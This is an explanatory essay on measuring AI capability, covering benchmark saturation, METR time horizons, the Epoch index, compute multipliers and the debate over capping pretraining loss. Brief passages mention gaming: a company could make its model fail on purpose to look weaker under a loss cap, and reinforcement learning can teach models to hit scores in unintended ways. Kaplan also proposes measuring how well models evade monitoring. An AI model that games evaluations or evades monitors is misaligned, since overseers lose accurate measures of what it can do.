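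Cost depends on wages, chip prices and discounts as well as on ability. If a company halves the price of its model, customers get twice as much work per dollar from the same model.

Compute measures how much calculation goes into a system. If one model needs ten times as much compute as another to produce the same answers, it is the worse design. The ratio of compute between two models does not show how much capability the extra calculation added.

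Error rates are closer to what most people want to know, but they count a misspelt word and a collapsed bridge equally unless someone weights the errors. The same improvement in error rate can also have very different effects. One example is a job with 100 steps that must all go right, where mistakes at different steps are independent.

| Chance of an error at each step | Chance of completing the job |
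|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

The first tenfold fall in errors makes success nearly 14,000 times as likely, and the second about two and a half times as likely. A developer could truthfully call either improvement ten times better, and customers would still not know much about what to expect.

Son's most testable use of his number also concerned errors. At the 2024 meeting, he hoped for self-driving cars that would cut accidents to one ten-thousandth. Regulators could test this by counting accidents over a given distance. But better brakes and lower speeds might account for part of the reduction, so reaching that target would not show that the cars were 10,000 times as intelligent as human drivers.

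### Why capability has no natural vertical axis

A chart of AI progress plots some measure of capability against time, and the choice of measure can determine the shape of the curve. If systems A, B and C are models that one company released a year apart, their test scores of 10, 20 and 40 make a curve that bends upward. Plotted by number of doublings, the same scores make a straight line. On another version of the test, where the models score 10, 35 and 40, progress seems to be levelling off. A reader can't tell from such a chart whether AI progress is speeding up without a reason to prefer one of these measures.

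Taken literally, a doubling score implies that the single year's work between B and C would be as large an advance as everything from the first computers to B, since C is 20 points above B and B is 20 points above zero. That seems wrong, but our sense of ability may compress differences, just as our sense of loudness greatly compresses differences in sound energy. No current experiment can show whether the doubling score or the intuition is closer to the truth.

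Judging a model's capability from a chart of test scores takes two inferences. The first is from the score to skill at the kind of question on the test, and the second is from that skill to whatever the reader cares about, such as doing good research. A model with a higher score is probably better at research too, so the order of models is usually reliable. The size of the difference between them is reliable only if both relationships are nearly exact, and there is little reason to think that they are for AI.

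Measuring temperature once posed a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, so thermometers that agreed at two fixed points could differ slightly in between. Thermodynamics eventually gave physicists a scale that had a true zero and did not depend on any particular liquid. A theory of intelligence might one day do the same for capability. But early thermometers nearly agreed, and their makers could check them against freezing and boiling water. AI progress can look linear on one measure and exponential on another, and there are few comparable fixed points for checking those measures.

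Until a theory gives intelligence a unit, it is usually better to ask about something specific, such as how many security flaws a model finds in a week or what a correct diagnosis costs. The gap between people and goldfish is enormous even though it has no unit either, so the lack of a unit is no evidence that the gap between AI and people is small or will stay small.

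## Measuring by tasks

Most measurement of AI compares how models and people do on particular tasks, without using a theory of intelligence. The simplest comparison is the share of questions each gets right.

### When benchmark scores stop rising

For several years the standard benchmark for language models was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from astronomy to international law, where random guessing gets 25%. The journalist Timothy B. Lee describes its rise and decline in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). When MMLU came out in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 led with 43.9%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 got 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting the scores. Researchers call the benchmark saturated because the best models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, and the differences between them could be noise.

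The scores stalled below 100% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A model that knew every correct answer would score about 93%. A score of 97% would be worrying because the model would probably have learned the faulty answers too.

Errors in the answer key also hide differences between strong models. Suppose the key to a true-or-false test is wrong on 5% of questions. A model that is right 98% of the time will score about 93.2%, and one that is right 99.9% of the time will score about 94.9%. The second model makes a twentieth as many mistakes but scores less than two points higher. Human graders cause the same problem when they mark answers by judgement. A model that understands the subject better than its graders loses marks when they mistake its correct answers for errors.

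The usual remedy is a harder test. MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, helped write one called Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025. The best model score was 13.4% when the exam was released and 44.7% by April 2026. But the later score can't be compared directly with 86.4% on another exam, and somebody still has to know the answers to the harder questions.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on questions that most people can answer. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote questions that at least one of five models got wrong, then kept only those that at least three out of four people solved with no more than pen and paper. They also wrote three close variants of each question, which made 136 families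 of four.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the models, answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try. People answered only the 136 original questions, and individuals got 90.8% of those right. A reviewer attributed all their misses to the person rather than the question. The model therefore did better than individual people on a test of things that people find easy, though the comparison is rough. Dropping the questions that people found hard raised the human score from 80.3%, while choosing questions that models had got wrong put the models at a disadvantage.

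Kelly and colleagues were more interested in whether a model gets such questions right every time. Their main measure counts a family of four questions as passed only if all sixteen answers are correct, four to each question. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4% of families, and the top five models averaged 85.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was only 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on this measure. Nearly every model reached 99% or 100% on the best-case measure, which requires only one correct answer out of sixteen. That requirement is very easy to meet, which accounts for some of the gap between best-case and consistent performance.

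GPT-6.2 Astra answers correctly 97.8% of the time, and it tends to fail on the same few questions. If its mistakes fell at random, it would get a question right sixteen times in a row only about 70% of the time, but it does much better than that. Allowing it four tries at each question raises its score only to 97.9%, so its errors come mostly from a small set of questions it can't answer. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

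About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and more computation helped little with these errors. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its consistent score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

Nobody gave the sixteen-answer test to people. Someone who is right 90.8% of the time and makes mistakes at random would pass it for only about 21% of families. Real people would probably do better, since they too tend to repeat particular mistakes. Without a human baseline, a score of 92.4% shows that a model has flaws, but not whether the model is less reliable than people.

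### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which METR expects the model to have a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task, usually with the same instructions and tools, and scores the results automatically. Finally it fits an S-shaped curve that predicts success from human time. The curve has the form

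probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on individual tasks varies. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, around the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at the time, that model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

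| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

The first five values come from Lee. The last comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

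METR needed the update because its earlier tasks had become too easy. METR (2026) called the set "nearly saturated" in a February progress report, and in May it added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Finding the 50% point requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. The hardest tasks in the set took people about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of them, so its 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. Recent models' horizons also fell by up to 20% when METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical fitting in March, while those of older models changed less.

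Longer tasks are expensive to time. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so a single human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the tasks added in November as "estimated" to take people far longer than the old ones. As time horizons grow, more of the human completion times will probably be estimated rather than measured.

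METR used expert estimates, or times from its own checks of the tasks, where it had no reliable human time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, which include tasks that none of the people tested finished. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much better established than any single model's horizon. An error that makes every human time too long by the same factor moves all the horizons together and leaves the doubling time unchanged.

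None of these corrections helps with a task that no person could ever finish. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 when AI proved it, and nobody knows how long an unaided person would have needed, or whether anyone would have proved it. METR could record only that the task takes longer than anyone has spent on it. Adding up the hours of everyone who tried wouldn't give a horizon either. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

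Time is a ratio scale, but a task's difficulty need not increase in proportion to its length. Lee calculates that GPT-5 could complete tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could, since three hours is 5,400 times two seconds, but strictly those tasks were 5,400 times as long. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

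The horizons in the table also come from tidy tasks with automatic scoring, mostly in software. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It has also found that models succeed substantially less often when people judge the work as a whole. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

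### One score from many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score based on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that each model has one capability and that each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

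A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and a hard one has a difficulty of 3, both with a slope of 2.

| Model | Capability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| B | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| C | 3 | 98% | 50% |

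The step from A to B mostly raises scores on the easy benchmark, while the equal step from B to C mostly raises scores on the hard one. Researchers who looked only at the easy benchmark would think progress was slowing.

The formula can also be used in reverse to place a model on the scale from its score. If a fourth model takes only the easy benchmark and gets 73%, its odds of a correct answer are 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, and dividing by the slope puts the model half a unit above the benchmark's difficulty, at 1.5. The formula then predicts a score of about 5% on the hard benchmark, which can be checked by running it. Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the models' positions, looking for the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that had never taken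 the same test could then be placed on one scale, as long as other models' scores linked their benchmarks.

The numbers on that scale are partly arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the differences between them, so the predicted scores stay the same. The scores also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is multiplied by 10 and every slope is divided by 10. For example, Model B would then have a capability of 20, and the hard benchmark would have a difficulty of 30 and a slope of 0.2. The result, 0.2 × (20 − 30), is −2, the same as 2 × (2 − 3).

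Ho and colleagues set their scale by fixing one benchmark's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, which is 46% higher. For the published index, Epoch AI set the same two models at 130 and 150, which makes GPT-5 only 15% higher. Neither percentage is meaningful, because both depend on an arbitrary choice of zero point.

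Comparing rates of growth is more defensible, because shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change the ratio between two rates. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points on the published index. The rate nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Their method for detecting accelerations isn't very dependable, since it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average in simulations with no acceleration. But Epoch AI's later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also reports strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures. Those three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

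Progress may have sped up again since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company from the inside. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

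All these rates assume that the index has equal steps, but Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability does. The S-shaped formula is a convenient choice, and a curve with a different shape would space the models differently.

The index agrees fairly well with time horizons. Ho and colleagues derived a formula for converting one into the other when the best model in their data scored about 150. GPT-6 Astra now scores 166, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The formula converts that score to a horizon of roughly 36 hours, close to the working week in the November reports. This is a good result for an extrapolation so far beyond the original data, though both measures draw heavily on programming.

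The score depends on which benchmarks go into it. GPT-6 Astra is two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it on software engineering alone. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the index without changing any questions. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

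### Getting more from the same experiments

A measure can avoid arbitrary units by counting something AI developers already pay for. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the computing time a researcher needs to reach a given result. It uses eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing a model's training data. The person or model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same AI programmer writes and runs the code for everyone. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on a single high-end chip.

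If the expert needs 40 hours of experimental compute to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier is a true ratio, so a laboratory with twice the multiplier would get the same result in half the time on the same hardware. It wouldn't necessarily get that result with half as many chips, because experiments run one after another allow more learning than experiments run side by side.

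The baseline was the best human attempt on each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, so the model was typically compared with the best of about three people. The experts came from organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the subject beforehand but did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly in salary, and an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282. A model with the same budget as the experts might do considerably better.

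The multiplier would change with different problems, experts or time limits. Jaffe and Sherburn tested two models on versions of four problems with the scoring rule hidden, as it usually is in real research. The multiplier roughly halved for these models, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did the experts' submissions.

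The same attempts also give two very different rates of progress. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, counting a deliberately weak solution as 0 and the expert's result as 1. Those scores have doubled only every 14.6 months. Reaching an expert's result sooner has evidently been easier than getting a much better one.

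### Registering a system far above every human

A percentage score can show only a limited lead. If people get 90.8% of the questions right, no system can beat them by more than 9.2 points, however capable it is. Test designers can avoid this limit by using problems that nobody has solved, as long as a computer can check the answers. The human score is then zero, so any success shows that the system did something people had not done, but not how far it surpasses them.

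Easy questions could in principle reveal superhuman reliability. Researchers would need about 30,000 answers with no errors to show with reasonable confidence that a system makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000. Kelly and colleagues collected 3,264 answers per model, so such a test is feasible, though it would also need an almost error-free answer key.

Human lifespans set an upper limit on the time horizon. A working career of 40 years is about 80,000 hours, which is eleven doublings above a 40-hour week. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow from a week to a career in a little over three years. A longer horizon would refer to tasks that no single person has time to finish.

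The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index has no upper limit, but it needs benchmarks on which even the best model makes some mistakes. The predicted score approaches 100% as capability rises but never reaches it, so if a model got everything right, a higher capability estimate would always fit its results better. Ho and colleagues keep the estimate finite by adding a small penalty for extreme values, but a perfect model's score would then depend largely on the size of that penalty.

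Epoch AI's table also lists only models, so it has no human level to measure from. Giving people the same benchmarks might not supply one, because the formula assumes a benchmark is equally difficult for everyone. Kelly and colleagues found that people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, one of the models' weakest areas. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. Choosing questions that models had previously failed may have exaggerated the negative correlation, but a single capability score would still describe people and models together rather poorly.

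Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems on which the best possible score is far beyond what experts achieve. The multiplier is more limited, because in a direct comparison with an expert it depends only on how soon a model matches the expert's final score. If the model's first experiment takes half an hour and beats the expert's 40 hours of work, the multiplier is 80, and a better first experiment of the same length would not raise it. Jaffe and Sherburn partly avoid this limit by comparing some models with another model and multiplying the ratios together. Stronger reference models could extend the scale a long way, but a multiplier of 1,000 would then come mostly from comparisons between models, at scores that no expert had reached.

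## Measuring by prediction

Benchmarks saturate, so researchers have to keep writing harder ones. Text prediction avoids this problem because developers can score a model on any text it has not seen by comparing its predictions with the text itself. Perplexity, the measure that Altman and Brockman suggested for limiting AI relative to people, is one such score.

### Loss and perplexity

A language model predicts text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. If the model gave the first token a probability of p₁, the second p₂ and so on for n tokens, then

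loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". With some invented probabilities, it goes like this:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability the model gave it | Minus the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 10% | 2.303 |
| I really | like | 50% | 0.693 |
| I really like | chocolate | 20% | 1.609 |

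The loss is the average of the last column, 1.535. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.535, or about 4.64. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 4.64 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. If the model had given "chocolate" a probability of 0.1%, the loss on that one token would have been 6.9, more than doubling the overall loss. A model therefore can't lower its loss by exaggerating its certainty. Developers measure loss on text held out of the training data, because a model could otherwise do well by memorising.

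### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

Suppose a model gives four possible next words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A program can store the most likely word as 0, the second most likely as 10, and the other two as 110 and 111. No code is the beginning of another, so a string of codes can be read in only one way. Storing a word takes 1.75 bits on average, instead of the 2 bits needed if all four codes were the same length. The program that unpacks the file runs the same model on the words it has already recovered, so it gets the same probabilities and can work out which code stands for which word.

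The ideal code length for a token, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, which is the token's loss in different units. When this length isn't a whole number, arithmetic coding can still come close to the ideal by encoding the whole passage as one number, which adds at most about two bits to the total. The compressed file's size in bits is therefore almost exactly the text's average loss per token, multiplied by the number of tokens and divided by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2).

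If a compressor shrinks a text to k bits, we can also treat it as a predictor that gave the text a probability of 2^−k. A better compressor is therefore, by definition, a better predictor. Pachocki relies on this equivalence when he describes pretraining as training a compressor.

Prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent, so even a simple compressor is a predictor. The program that makes zip files is a poor one that mostly exploits repeated strings. Predicting much better requires abilities associated with intelligence. Suppose a file of computer code contains a test that states what a function should return. A predictor that relies only on which words tend to appear together will spread its probability over many values, while one that can work out what the function does will put nearly all its probability on the right value.

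### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures on 22 November 2026. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the company had tracked the score privately since at least 2019. The table gives the main figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with the perplexity and typical probability (a geometric mean) that each implies.

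| Model or stage | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Models begin resolving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

These differences look small given the gap in ability between a chatbot of 2022 and a system that does new mathematics, but they add up over a long text. Storing a typical thousand tokens of the test text would take about 1,430 bits with GPT-3.5 and about 1,100 with a model that has a loss of 0.76.

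Pachocki's forecast for the last row is an extrapolation. He wrote that he did not know what the new capabilities would be and that "we may not be testing for them today". The other rows give little help in predicting them, because OpenAI matched losses to abilities only after seeing what the models could do. Researchers can predict loss quite well, but not the abilities that come with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

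The figures rest on a narrow sample of text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), describes it as a fixed held-out set from OpenAI's codebase, which the company used to test 13 models. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits the set is small. A model's loss on this set measures how well it predicts one company's code, which may not indicate how well it predicts other text, such as poetry or medical notes.

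Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the loss curve and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Falling from 0.76 to the window of 0.70 to 0.68 would take five or six months at the newer rate and about three years at the older one.

Neither rate is a safe guide. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the bend probably arose because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw notes that Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, much of the steep stretch is catching up, and the average since GPT-3.5, roughly 0.06 a year, may be a better guide. At that rate, the window would come a year or somewhat more after 0.76.

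Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape is an artifact of measurement. OpenAI's newer models may have trained on more code, which would make them improve faster on a code test than in general. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked something similar on models whose weights anyone can download. He measured their loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended, and found that the three sets of scores correlated strongly. This makes Ord's worry less likely to be right, though Ivanov could not run the test on OpenAI's models.

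### The floor under the loss

No predictor can reach a loss of zero on real text, because some of what people write can't be known in advance. If a file contains a randomly generated password made of digits, even the best possible prediction has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on each digit. The uncertainty is usually smaller. If a programmer was equally likely to call a variable "count" or "total", the best possible loss is 0.69. The average of these unavoidable losses is the floor, also called the entropy of the text or the irreducible loss.

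Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the problems with his measure. The floor determines how much of the possible improvement has already happened. Between GPT-3.5 and the models that began solving open problems, loss fell by 0.23. If the floor is 0.5, GPT-3.5 had 0.49 of removable loss, and the later models had eliminated 47% of it. If the floor is 0.7, GPT-3.5 had only 0.29 of removable loss, and the later models had eliminated 79%.

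| Assumed floor | Removable loss at 0.99 | Share eliminated by 0.76 | Share of the rest eliminated by going on to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 47% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 59% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 79% | Impossible |

The last row shows that models can't reach the lower end of Pachocki's window if the floor is 0.7. His forecast assumes a floor below 0.68, and he may well have internal evidence for that.

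Developers can estimate the floor by extrapolation. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI trained small models, some with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and measured their loss on held-out company code. It then fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is compute, b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. As compute grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches c. The formula predicted GPT-4's final loss very accurately.

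But an accurate prediction of the next model's loss doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the floor. Under the formula, each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, the loss above the floor shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose one such multiplication took the loss from 0.99 to 0.76. Floors of 0.5 and 0.7 both fit those two points exactly, but multiplying compute by the same factor again would bring the loss to about 0.64 with the lower floor and 0.71 with the higher one. OpenAI can estimate the floor, c, more accurately with many measurements, but the estimate still depends on the formula holding far beyond the data. A change in training methods can also shift the whole curve, as the events of 2026 suggest.

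The floor also depends on what information the predictor has. Someone who attended the planning meeting might know that the variable would be called "total", a choice that looks random from the file alone. The floor also varies between texts, even within code. All code follows strict grammar and repeats itself, which makes it easier to predict, but some programs are more predictable than others. A loss of 0.76 might therefore be mediocre on one company's programs and close to perfect on another's.

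Loss has a true zero, unlike IQ or a capability index, so a loss of 0.76 can correctly be described as 23% below 0.99. But that percentage compares amounts of surprise, so calling the later model 23% more intelligent would be no better justified than calling it 47% or 79% more intelligent.

### Comparing one company with another

Companies cut text into tokens differently, and this alone can change the loss. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, with a total surprise of 1,000. If one model's software cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's cuts it into 1,250, their losses are 1.0 and 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would seem much closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff correctly replied that adjusting for this is easy. Dividing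 the total surprise by the number of characters gives both models the same score. Ivanov made a correction of this kind. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's own curve may lack one, since the company changed how it cuts text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

A harder problem is that each company tests on its own private code. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in reply to Pachocki. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), he holds that outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two curves, not their levels. Even slopes can mislead, because in the example above, cutting each model's total surprise by a tenth lowers one loss by 0.10 and the other by 0.08. Readers can safely compare how much each company's progress has sped up relative to its own past.

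A shared test text would remove much of this difficulty. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a reasonable third party could make one fairly easily. The text would have to stay secret, since a company that trained on it could get a very low loss without having built a better model.

Even then, the result would partly reflect how closely each company's training data resembled the test. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, faced this problem when they trained small models on public datasets from different years. They used ten benchmarks because comparing loss on a fixed text would have been unfair. At the largest scale they tried, improvements in data between 2019 and 2025 helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and improvements in model design helped as much as using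 3.7 times the compute. So a large part of recent progress comes from changes in training data, and those changes make loss on a fixed text hard to interpret.

A company that wanted a worse score could easily get one. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. If a Z appears in the test, the model's loss and perplexity are infinite, even though the model could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch this at once, but subtler versions might be harder to spot, so Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training programs and datasets and to try extra training that brings out hidden abilities. They also doubt that the line between gaming and ordinary research would always be clear, for example if a company began training its models to predict several tokens at a time.

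This weakness becomes serious when a company is allowed to continue only if its model's loss is high. It matters much less when loss is only a research tool, because a developer has no reason to deceive itself.

### What happens after pretraining

Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what users notice. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Yet over much of that period, METR's time horizon for OpenAI's best models rose from four minutes to three hours.

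Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. He has three objections to using it as a limit. To support the first, that it misses gains from reinforcement learning, he set OpenAI's losses beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage lists the figures:

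| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher, and o3 scores another 6.5 points above o1 at practically the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses and score 130, 133 and 140.

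AECI appears to use roughly the same scale as Epoch AI's public index, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both. Ivanov cites an Epoch trend of 16.6 points a year for the best models, so 22 points would be more than a year of progress not reflected in the loss.

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less, so ranking the two by loss gives the wrong order. However, GPT-4.5 also beat GPT-4o by 10 points, and neither had been trained to reason at length as o1 and o3 had. Among models that get similar training after pretraining, lower loss still seems to go with higher capability. The figures are good evidence against using loss alone to measure capability, and they are compatible with Pachocki's view that later training makes use of what pretraining provides.

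Kaplan's second objection is that developers can shift the number by changing how they set up training or format the test. His third is that if companies agreed to cap pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warned "may be a more dangerous path", as The Rupture Brief reports. Reinforcement learning trains models to get high scores, and they can learn to do so in ways their developers did not intend, so the cap might reduce one risk and raise another.

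He proposes using several measures together, covering overall capability, how well a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also raises the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies, and offers to share data with OpenAI and others. A set of measures is harder to game than one, but someone must decide what to do when only one measure crosses its limit, which a single number was supposed to avoid.

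Pachocki had already acknowledged four problems with using loss, which Larsen and colleagues list: losses are hard to compare between companies, they do not correspond to any particular dangerous ability, they miss advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. He proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". He and Kaplan disagree mostly about how much further models could improve with the pretraining they already have. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that later training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the cap. In that case, a cap on loss would come too late. The cap would work much better if reinforcement learning soon runs out of abilities to draw out of existing pretrained models.

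#### How much progress loss leaves out

Ivanov tried to measure this with 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and the loss of its pretrained version. The coefficient on the date, which estimates how fast scores rise when loss stays the same, was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a whole improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace remained at fixed loss, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

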